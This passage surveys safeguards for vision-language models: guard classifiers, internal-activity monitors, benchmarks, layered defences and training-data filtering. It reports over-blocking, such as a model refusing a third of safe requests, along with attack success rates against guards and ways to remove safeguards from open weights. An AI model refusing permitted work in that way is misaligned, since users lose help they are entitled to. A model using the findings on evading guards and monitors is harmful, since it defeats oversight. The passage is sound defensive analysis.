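An inference-time filter is a classifier that checks inputs or outputs while a model is in use. It only has to recognise harmful material when it appears in a conversation, whereas a developer can't make a model unlearn something until somebody discovers that the model has learned it. The filter is usually a separate AI model called a guard model, or guard. It leaves the VLM unchanged, so the developer can update or replace the filter without retraining the VLM.

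### One request, from upload to answer

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a user who uploads a photograph of a dish and asks how to serve it, because the request is harmless if the food is fresh but unsafe if it has spoiled.

An input filter checks the request before the VLM answers and can block it. Some systems run one classifier on the image and another on the text, while others give both to a single guard model. The filter has to predict from the request alone whether the answer would be harmful.

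A request that passes the input filter goes to the VLM, which may refuse it because of its safety training. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that VLMs are more likely to answer harmful requests when their vectors for images lie further from their vectors for text. This gap forms during pre-training and persists through fine-tuning. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, report that VLMs sometimes overlook a hazard in a picture and sometimes refuse because they read too much into a sensitive picture. The training data in *ContraSafe-VL* therefore covers how a picture should affect the judgement, as well as which reply is better.

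The developer can also monitor the VLM's internal activity. *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a small classifier that combines the VLM's internal representations from several layers at each token and calculates a risk score for each category of harm. Some versions also keep a running summary of earlier tokens, since a harmful passage may contain no single harmful word. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes comparing the model's predictions from the image alone, the text alone and both together, and treating an unusual mismatch as a sign of an attack.

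Monitoring can stop an answer partway through. Many services display text as the model writes it, so a check on the finished answer may come too late. Of the unsafe answers that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length. The request also affects the model's internal activity, so some of these early warnings may have come from the request rather than from the few words written by then.

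Finally, the output check examines the answer, ideally together with the image and the question. Of all these stages, it best makes up for the weaknesses of training-data filtering, because it works the same way wherever the VLM's knowledge came from. The VLM might have learned a dangerous fact from a caption that the filter missed, pieced it together from harmless samples, inherited it from its language model or read it on a page the user uploaded. In each case, the fact must appear in the answer to be useful to anyone, and the check can catch it there if it identifies the fact as harmful.

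Most guards only sort material into safe and unsafe, but He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, trained one called JudiAct to choose among four actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. In their example, a user asks where the lift is, and the photograph shows flames and smoke. Sending the user to the lift would be dangerous and refusing would not help, so the system should warn the user and give directions for getting out safely. If the user wants to use a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the system should first ask what type it is. When pairs of people labelled cases for this project, they chose different actions 14.5% of the time. Only 2% of those disagreements were between allow and refuse, and the rest involved warn or review.

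### When harmless parts make a harmful whole

The food in the user's photograph may be fresh or spoiled, and the user may want advice on serving it or only a description. Of these four combinations, only advice on serving spoiled food is unsafe. A guard that checks only the picture must either block the harmless description of spoiled food or allow the dangerous advice, while one that checks only the words cannot distinguish fresh food from spoiled.

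*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIUO, a benchmark built from cases of this kind. One of the mildest cases pairs a picture of a library with a message from a user who has finished all their exams and wants to sing to share the joy. Others concern self-harm, crime, privacy and religion. The researchers wrote 167 cases by hand and produced another 102 with help from GPT-4o. To confirm that the inputs looked harmless, they ran them through the safety filters of GPT-4V and Gemini, which rated about 95% and 96% of them as safe, respectively.

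People then judged how 15 VLMs responded to the handwritten cases. The best, GPT-4V, gave a safe response 53.3% of the time, and 12 of the 15 were below 50%. A safe response could still be useless, for example if the model refused to talk to someone in distress, so Wang and colleagues also counted responses that were both safe and helpful. GPT-4o gave such a response in 46.7% of cases.

All of those models are now old, but He and colleagues' results from November 2026 suggest that adding a guard does little for such cases. Without a guard, their small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, gave a safe and helpful response to 47.3% of the SIUO cases. They then tried eight guards, including JudiAct. When the guards checked the input, all eight lowered the score, to between 18.6% and 43.7%. When the guards checked the output, only one raised it, to 47.9%, which is one more case out of 167. This is partly because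 most guards can only replace an answer with a refusal, and a refusal seldom counts as helpful.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested joint understanding on a larger scale. Its benchmark contains 8,187 pairs, each made up of a real photograph and a written query, in 15 categories of harm. Three people rated each image alone, each text alone and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers sensitive subjects without harmful intent, such as a question about what one could make with the mixtures in a chemistry textbook. Of the 27 possible combinations of image, text and pair ratings, ten never occurred. For instance, an unsafe text always made the pair unsafe.

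The team then asked VLMs to classify the pairs. Accuracy was around 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when the image and the text were each safe and only the pair was unsafe. Choosing among the three labels at random would have scored 33%. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified the image and the text correctly when shown each alone. This indicates that many of the failures came from combining the two, and that better recognition of images or text would not fix them.

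Across 17 models, the best F1 score for separating unsafe image-text pairs from the rest was 74.6%, shared by GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Individual human raters scored 91%, but this is slightly inflated because each rater's own vote counted towards the correct answer. Telling models to assess the image, the text and the combination in turn raised the scores of two of the weaker models by about nine points and barely changed those of three stronger ones. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the current gap between models and humans is uncertain.

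A model can also misjudge a single picture. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) collected about 1,500 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as swastikas and assaults, for *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, presented at USENIX Security. Most of the eight VLMs they tested recognised what the images showed but sometimes classified it as safe. The open-source models also distinguished unsafe concepts less consistently in pictures than in text. Reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the models' own answers, improved their judgements of images without harming their general abilities.

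High scores on other benchmarks may be weak evidence of joint understanding. Zhang and colleagues examined five public benchmarks in which safety is supposed to depend on both picture and request, and found that a classifier could predict the labels of each from the images alone. They then built 600 groups with the same structure as the food example, so that no rule based on only the picture or only the words could pick out the unsafe combination more than half the time. Simple classifiers using two VLMs' internal activity succeeded in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups. That activity therefore contained the necessary information, at least for these rather uniform cases, even though VLMs often fail to act on it.

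### Training and testing an image guard

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe how they made a guard for images. They started with LAION-400M, a web dataset of image-text pairs, and used a classifier to find potentially harmful pictures. They then gave four VLMs the definition of each category, such as violence or self-harm, and kept a picture only if all four agreed that it belonged there. For each remaining picture they generated six different question-answer pairs, because training on a single pair made the guard worse at understanding images in general.

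They fine-tuned an existing VLM on this material, tested it and examined its mistakes. If a mistake involved something the written policy did not cover, GPT-4o updated the policy. Several models, including the guard, then voted on which training images to keep, and the guard's vote counted for more in each round. The team repeated the process until the results stopped improving.

Next, they changed how much each token of an answer counted in training. If *L* is the error on a token and *m* its weight, the training minimised

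Σ*mL* / Σ*m*,

with a larger *m* for the tokens that state the verdict. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and only one gives the verdict. With equal weights, the verdict makes up 2% of the total, but if its weight is ten times that of the others, it makes up 17%. Finally, they trained the guard to prefer correct answers over its own earlier mistakes.

On the team's own two test sets, SafeVision classified 92.0% and 91.3% of images correctly, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for GPT-4o. The first set came from the same collection process as the training data, which had discarded images on which the four VLMs disagreed. On UnsafeBench, a test set made by other researchers, SafeVision's lead shrank to 1.1 points (71.4% against 70.3%). SafeVision examines only the image, so it cannot detect harm that depends on the user's question.

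Newer guards check more of the conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built at NVIDIA that can consider the request, an image and the VLM's answer together, in 12 languages. The guard's training data includes photographs labelled by people, synthetic examples of rare harms, and many harmless charts and documents to reduce false alarms.

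SafeAtlas Guard was trained on 1.5 million examples. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used three older guard models to label the requests and answers, then converted the combinations of labels into five risk levels. The three models' labels often differed, and the team treated this as a sign that a case was doubtful. On 600 examples, the risk levels exactly matched the most common human judgement only 52.5% of the time, but were within one level of it 83.8% of the time.

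The table gives the main published results for these guards and for Alibaba's monitor.

| Guard | What it checks | Detection | Harmless inputs flagged | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision | Image | 91–92% accuracy on its makers' tests | – | 0.07 seconds, or 0.31 with an explanation |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Request, image and answer | F1 of 0.81 | 3.0% | 0.08 seconds |
| SafeAtlas Guard | Image, request or answer | F1 of 0.80 | – | – |
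| PGuard | The VLM's internal activity | F1 of 0.74 for requests and 0.80 for answers | 0.1–0.6% | 0.8–2.3% of total running time |

The rows are not directly comparable because each team chose its own tests. For example, Nemotron averaged an F1 of 0.81 on two benchmarks but 0.70 on the seven image benchmarks used for SafeAtlas Guard.

### Over-blocking and delay

Over-blocking means refusing or blocking requests that deserve an answer. Palaskar and colleagues measured it in two VLMs by changing the instructions that came with each request. When told to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe requests, but also 62.4% of borderline ones and 34.7% of safe ones. When told to be helpful, it refused only 10.4% of borderline requests and 4.6% of safe ones, but its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to 53.9%. The instruction mainly changed how cautious the model was overall, without making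 it much better at telling the cases apart.

As with training data, when harmful requests are rare, most blocks are mistaken even if the false-positive rate is low. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard blocks 90% of harmful requests and 3% of the rest, 97% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Input and output checks can each add false alarms.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what people upload. *PGuard* flagged at most 0.6% of harmless requests with images, which came from collections of everyday captions and questions about pictures. Nemotron's false alarms came mostly from scanned documents and forms, which can look like private information. That would be a serious weakness for a VLM used in an office, and hard to fix by raising the threshold, since hazardous knowledge is likely to appear in documents and diagrams too.

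Checking the output can reduce over-blocking because the guard can assess whether the VLM's answer was harmless. In He and colleagues' comparison, the most cautious guard, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, raised the average safety score on five sets of harmful requests from 76.5% to 92.7% when it checked the input. But on four sets that also test helpfulness and attention to context, the average fell from 67.2% to 47.8%. When it checked the output instead, the averages were 90.1% and 61.5%, so users regained much of the lost help with a small loss of safety.

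Guards that write out their reasoning take far longer. JudiAct took a median of 4.5 seconds per case because it writes short notes on the facts, the conditions and the rules before deciding. One way to limit the delay is to screen all requests with a fast classifier and send only suspicious ones to a slower guard. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a classifier that took 0.2 milliseconds. Requiring both stages to agree cut false alarms to about 1% or less, but caught fewer unsafe requests than the fast classifier alone, because the slower stage also rejected many correct warnings.

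### What guards miss

A guard can miss the same material as the filter that cleaned the training data if a developer uses one classifier for both jobs, or if the two classifiers learned from the same source. SafeAtlas Guard learned to treat requests and answers as clearly safe when all three older guards classified them that way. If all three missed the same harmful material, the new guard probably misses it too, and it would add little protection for a VLM whose training data one of them had filtered.

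Two guards may also rely on similar lists of harms. SafeVision's training categories include violence, sexual content, crime and weapons, but none specifically covers hazardous knowledge. LlavaGuard, which has a similar list, missed nearly all the dangerous diagrams and records in FVH-Bench. An operator can add a missing category to SafeVision's written policy without retraining the guard, but has to notice first that it is missing.

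Text guards have a related weakness. When Alibaba researchers tested five of them on the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that several filtering experiments used, F1 scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. If every question counted as unsafe, those scores would mean the guards flagged between about 2% and 12% of them. The same guards scored between 0.88 and 0.95 on biology requests from another benchmark, SOSBench, probably because WMDP's questions look like ordinary exam questions. Letting such questions through may be right, since each is fairly harmless on its own, but a guard that does so does not replace filtering if the aim is to deny users the background knowledge for a dangerous project.

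Corrupted judgements are even harder to catch. Suppose mislabelled training samples have taught a VLM that a poisonous mushroom is edible, and it says so when a user uploads a photograph of one. A guard that checks only text would find nothing to flag in the reply. A guard that also receives the photograph would have to identify the mushroom correctly itself. The same applies when a VLM moderator describes a harmful image as safe. Qu and colleagues found that VLMs sometimes make this mistake without any tampering, so a second VLM might well make it too. A monitor of internal activity may not help either, because it relies on the representations of the model whose judgement is wrong.

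Performance can also fall sharply on unfamiliar material. Zhang and colleagues' fast classifiers caught between 30% and 41% of unsafe requests on photographs that were not in their training data. When some photographs appeared in both training and test data, one classifier's recall rose from 30% to 88%, so careless testing can make a classifier look much better than it is. When the team moved classifiers from one benchmark to another and reset the threshold, average recall was between 6% and 14%.

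People who try to get around a guard often succeed. On MM-SafetyBench, which uses images to draw out harmful answers, 41% of attempts succeeded against He and colleagues' VLM without a guard. With each of the eight guards, at least 25% still succeeded, whether the guard checked the input or the output. These attempts came from a fixed list, and an attacker who could study a particular guard and adapt to it would probably do better. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the training data they released could help people work out what their guard blocks and what it allows.

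Finally, people who run an open-weight VLM themselves can leave out any guard, even a built-in monitor such as Alibaba's. That monitor reads the VLM's internal activity without changing it, so removing the monitor doesn't make the VLM perform worse.

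## How the safeguards work together

Every safeguard described so far has gaps, so developers usually combine several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This approach, known as defence in depth, helps more when the safeguards have different gaps.

### Which safeguard covers which problem

In the table below, "shown" means that an experiment or investigation supports the entry, and the brackets give the kind of model or data it used. "Inferred" means that the entry follows from how the safeguard works or from evidence about something else.

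| Safeguard | Harmful data scraped by accident | Harmful data inserted on purpose | Information supplied during use | Later modification of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Shown: removes much dangerous knowledge (text) and some unsafe output (image generators). Inferred for VLMs | Shown: disguised samples can get through (text, VLM data) | Shown: little protection (text) | Shown: outlasts most unlearning (text), but can be cheap to undo (text, proteins) |
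| Dataset audits | Shown: found abuse images that filters had missed (LAION-5B) | Shown: caught most samples from known attacks, fewer from some redesigned ones (image-text data) | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: can measure how easily a capability returns, but cannot prevent it |
| Unlearning | Shown: removes part of the target knowledge, often with damage to related knowledge (VLMs) | Shown: worked on one kind of manipulation and failed on another (image classifiers) | Shown: circuit breaking helped (text), but context brought back some forgotten knowledge (VLM) | Shown: further training usually undoes it (text, VLMs) |
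| Inference-time filters | Shown: catch many harmful answers, but some miss nearly all dangerous diagrams (VLM guards) | Inferred: can catch recognisable harm, but probably not a false judgement | Inferred: the best-placed safeguard, if it checks images as well as text | Inferred: still works on the developer's own service, but anyone who runs the weights can remove it |

Training-data filtering and inference-time output filters complement each other well. Training-data filtering is most useful when somebody might retrain the model, which is also when an output filter is easiest to remove. It does least when the user supplies the missing information, and an output filter is most useful then. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can both remove the output filter and supply the information. No combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance* withstood further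 training together with supplied information.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a harmful answer reaches a user only if three safeguards all miss it, and that each one misses 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of cases. Now suppose that half of what the first safeguard misses falls in a blind spot that all three share. That half is 5% of all cases, and all of it gets through. The other half adds at most 0.05%, so the total is about 5%, some 50 times what independence would suggest.

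Improving the three safeguards outside their shared blind spot, or adding a fourth with the same blind spot, would hardly change the total. But a fourth safeguard that caught half the cases inside the blind spot would cut the total to about 2.5%, even if it caught nothing else.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over one that fails less often. In their example, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. From a theoretical review of seven alignment techniques, they tentatively conclude that many weaknesses are shared, though the review did not cover data filters.

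### Evidence on shared blind spots

Nobody appears to have measured how often a VLM's data filter, unlearning method and output guard fail on the same material. The closest measurement is in Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which studied checks on actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. One check used 174 fixed rules to search the text of each action for patterns. The others used language models as judges. The table shows what two pairs of checks missed among 560 actions that they should have blocked.

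| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share that all the checks miss together and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges come out at about 1.3 layers, so the second judge was worth roughly a third of an independent one. The rules and the judge come out at about two.

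A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing new among the actions that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions by itself, yet it caught two or three that each group of judges had missed. (These figures count a case sent to a human reviewer as a miss.)

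Matching uploads against known abuse images resembles the fixed rules in Yang's experiment, and running two VLM guards resembles the two judges. By analogy, a developer might gain more from combining a guard with file matching than from adding a second guard, at least for material already listed. But nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks, and the rules alone missed 52.9% on one set of unfamiliar actions. The judges may also have failed together because some cases were hard. Estimates of the share of overlapping failures due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

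The safeguards' errors could overlap more in future. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A developer who uses one family of VLMs to filter the training data, write the unlearning examples and check the answers should therefore expect some of the same mistakes at every stage.

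One safeguard can also hide the failure of another. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) shows that versions with all the production safeguards refused every request on one biosecurity test. An early version without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused, which showed that the model's own refusals were not working on this test. Testing only the complete product would not have exposed this problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

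Sometimes a safeguard is not running. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In the example with three independent safeguards, switching one off would raise the share of missed cases from 0.1% to 1%.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers have started to estimate the remaining risk based on how well safeguards work together as well as separately. For a VLM, that would mean testing each safeguard alone, and then all of them together, on the same harmful images and questions.

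### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate can still be too high if people can keep trying. If each attempt gets past all the safeguards with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If *r* is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If *r* is 5%, as in the example with a shared blind spot, 14 attempts give a better than even chance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says skilled attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts, which would correspond to a success rate of almost 7% per attempt.

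Real attempts are seldom independent. Repeating a request may only produce the same refusal, but someone who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. A developer that runs the model itself can also limit *n*. If it suspended an account after 20 attempts and *r* were 0.1%, that account would have about a 2% chance of succeeding, although a determined person could open more accounts.

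Refusals and output checks can fail on one request and work on the next, but training-data filtering either kept a fact out of the model or did not, so repeated attempts don't give it new chances to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that filtering left a particular fact in the model, and that refusals and output checks each miss 10% of requests for it. Multiplying these rates gives a single attempt a 0.1% chance of success. But 1,000 attempts together have only about a 10% chance, because there is a 90% chance that the model doesn't contain the fact. If the model does contain it, somebody who keeps trying will almost certainly get it.

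This advantage of filtering disappears if the user can supply the missing fact or the model can infer it from the rest of its training data.

### Closed and open-weight release

A developer that keeps its model closed can use all the safeguards, watch for abuse and correct mistakes. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The framework distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who run a model as released to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. The strongest users matter most, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues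 therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through further training. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

They still see some value in releasing a guard model with the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but it helps prevent accidental misuse, deters unskilled users and gives other companies something to build on.

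The framework sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously modified versions, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but it does not make the safeguards harder to remove once the weights are public.

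For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a version trained on filtered data and vetted users a full version. A virologist could then still get help that the public version can't give. The developer would have to pay for much of the training twice, protect the full model from theft and vet its users carefully. A VLM might need two versions of both its language model and its image encoder. Roland and colleagues' switchable modules could provide both versions from one training run, but researchers have tested them only at small scale.

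### What frameworks and regulators say about filtering

Tse and colleagues call removing hazardous training data "one of the most durable defenses currently available" for open-weight models. By contrast, they report that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. They also note that filtering does not protect against information supplied during use, and that researchers have not established which training content produces which capabilities. The framework therefore recommends combining filtering with other safeguards.

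The framework's case for durability rests on studies of text-only language models. Its other argument is that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. This is true, but it leaves open how hard it is to teach the capability from scratch. In a study published the month before the framework, Maiwald and colleagues taught their largest protein model such a capability with about $80 of computing time.

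GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026, lists five current practices. Two of them, filtering and post-training techniques, change the model. The other three are monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. The survey covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, so its inclusion of filtering suggests that developers filter out hazardous knowledge as well as illegal or explicit images.

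Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies use at least basic data filtering for safety, and Maiwald and colleagues call it one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that developers have sometimes pointed to filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. To support that justification, developers need to show that the filtering is hard to undo, not just that the released model lacks the capability it targeted.

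The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The July 2025 text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to adopt "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples, the first of which is "filtering and cleaning training data". Others include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and limiting early access to vetted users.

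These are only examples, so a company can sign the code without filtering for hazardous knowledge. The code's example of what to filter is data that might give a model undesirable propensities, such as written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. This is an odd choice, because O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for knowledge than for propensities.

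The code sets stricter requirements for results. Companies must make their mitigations robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning, given how they release the model. An open-weight developer could hardly meet that standard with an output filter that users can delete. Companies must also describe each mitigation and its limitations in a report to the EU's AI Office. But this chapter of the code applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, so many smaller VLM developers would not be covered.

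### Should filtering come first?

Supporters of putting filtering first argue that it is easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove or guard it later. Rathi and Radford point out that people keep finding easy ways around the refusals and classifiers that developers add after pre-training. AISI considers strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models because undoing it often takes much more computation than undoing later measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls data curation effective at making models resist misuse, but notes that robustness problems remain.

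Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also has legitimate uses. The biology that could help someone make a pathogen more harmful also helps people develop vaccines. GPT-6.2 Astra remained highly capable on SecureBio's biology benchmarks, so whatever filtering OpenAI did had left that ability largely in place, and protection against misuse depended on later safeguards. A company that sells a model to scientists may prefer to keep the ability and rely on those safeguards. Offering both a filtered model and a full one would ease the conflict between safety and usefulness, but only for companies that can control who uses each.

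Filtering may also be less effective when a model can search the web or read a photographed page, because the model may not need to have learned a fact in training. This matters less for scarce expert knowledge, which is harder to find than textbook facts.

Models may also rebuild what a filter removed. Filtered image generators still produced a substantial amount of unsafe output, and models can infer facts that are not stated in any training sample. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their classifier looks for text *about* a subject, so it may miss text that builds ability in that subject without mentioning it. However, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models at the sizes tested so far, which suggests that they cannot easily reconstruct the missing knowledge.

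*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls filtering "deceptively difficult", partly for practical reasons such as cost, classification errors, damage to dataset quality, the many languages on the web and cultural bias in deciding what counts as harmful. Developers of vision-language models face most of these problems with both text and images, and must also handle writing inside images.

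The case for filtering first is strongest when the material has no legitimate use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters that remove child sexual abuse material from training data as a priority. It says the science of preventing image-based abuse is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are agreeing on standards, getting companies to adopt them and making safeguards hard to remove. It also calls for methods that remove a model's ability to create fake nude images and survive further training of open models, because filtering out illegal images does not by itself prevent a model from combining legal ones.

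Filtering usually requires someone to decide what a model should not know. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, warns that filters built for safety could also remove information that a government or company wants to suppress. Only well-resourced organisations can feasibly train a model from scratch on altered data, but altering a public dataset can influence every model that others train on it, without their developers knowing. Publishing the filtering rules and the number of samples removed would make such changes easier to detect, though a detailed list of what a safety filter removed could also help someone looking for dangerous material.
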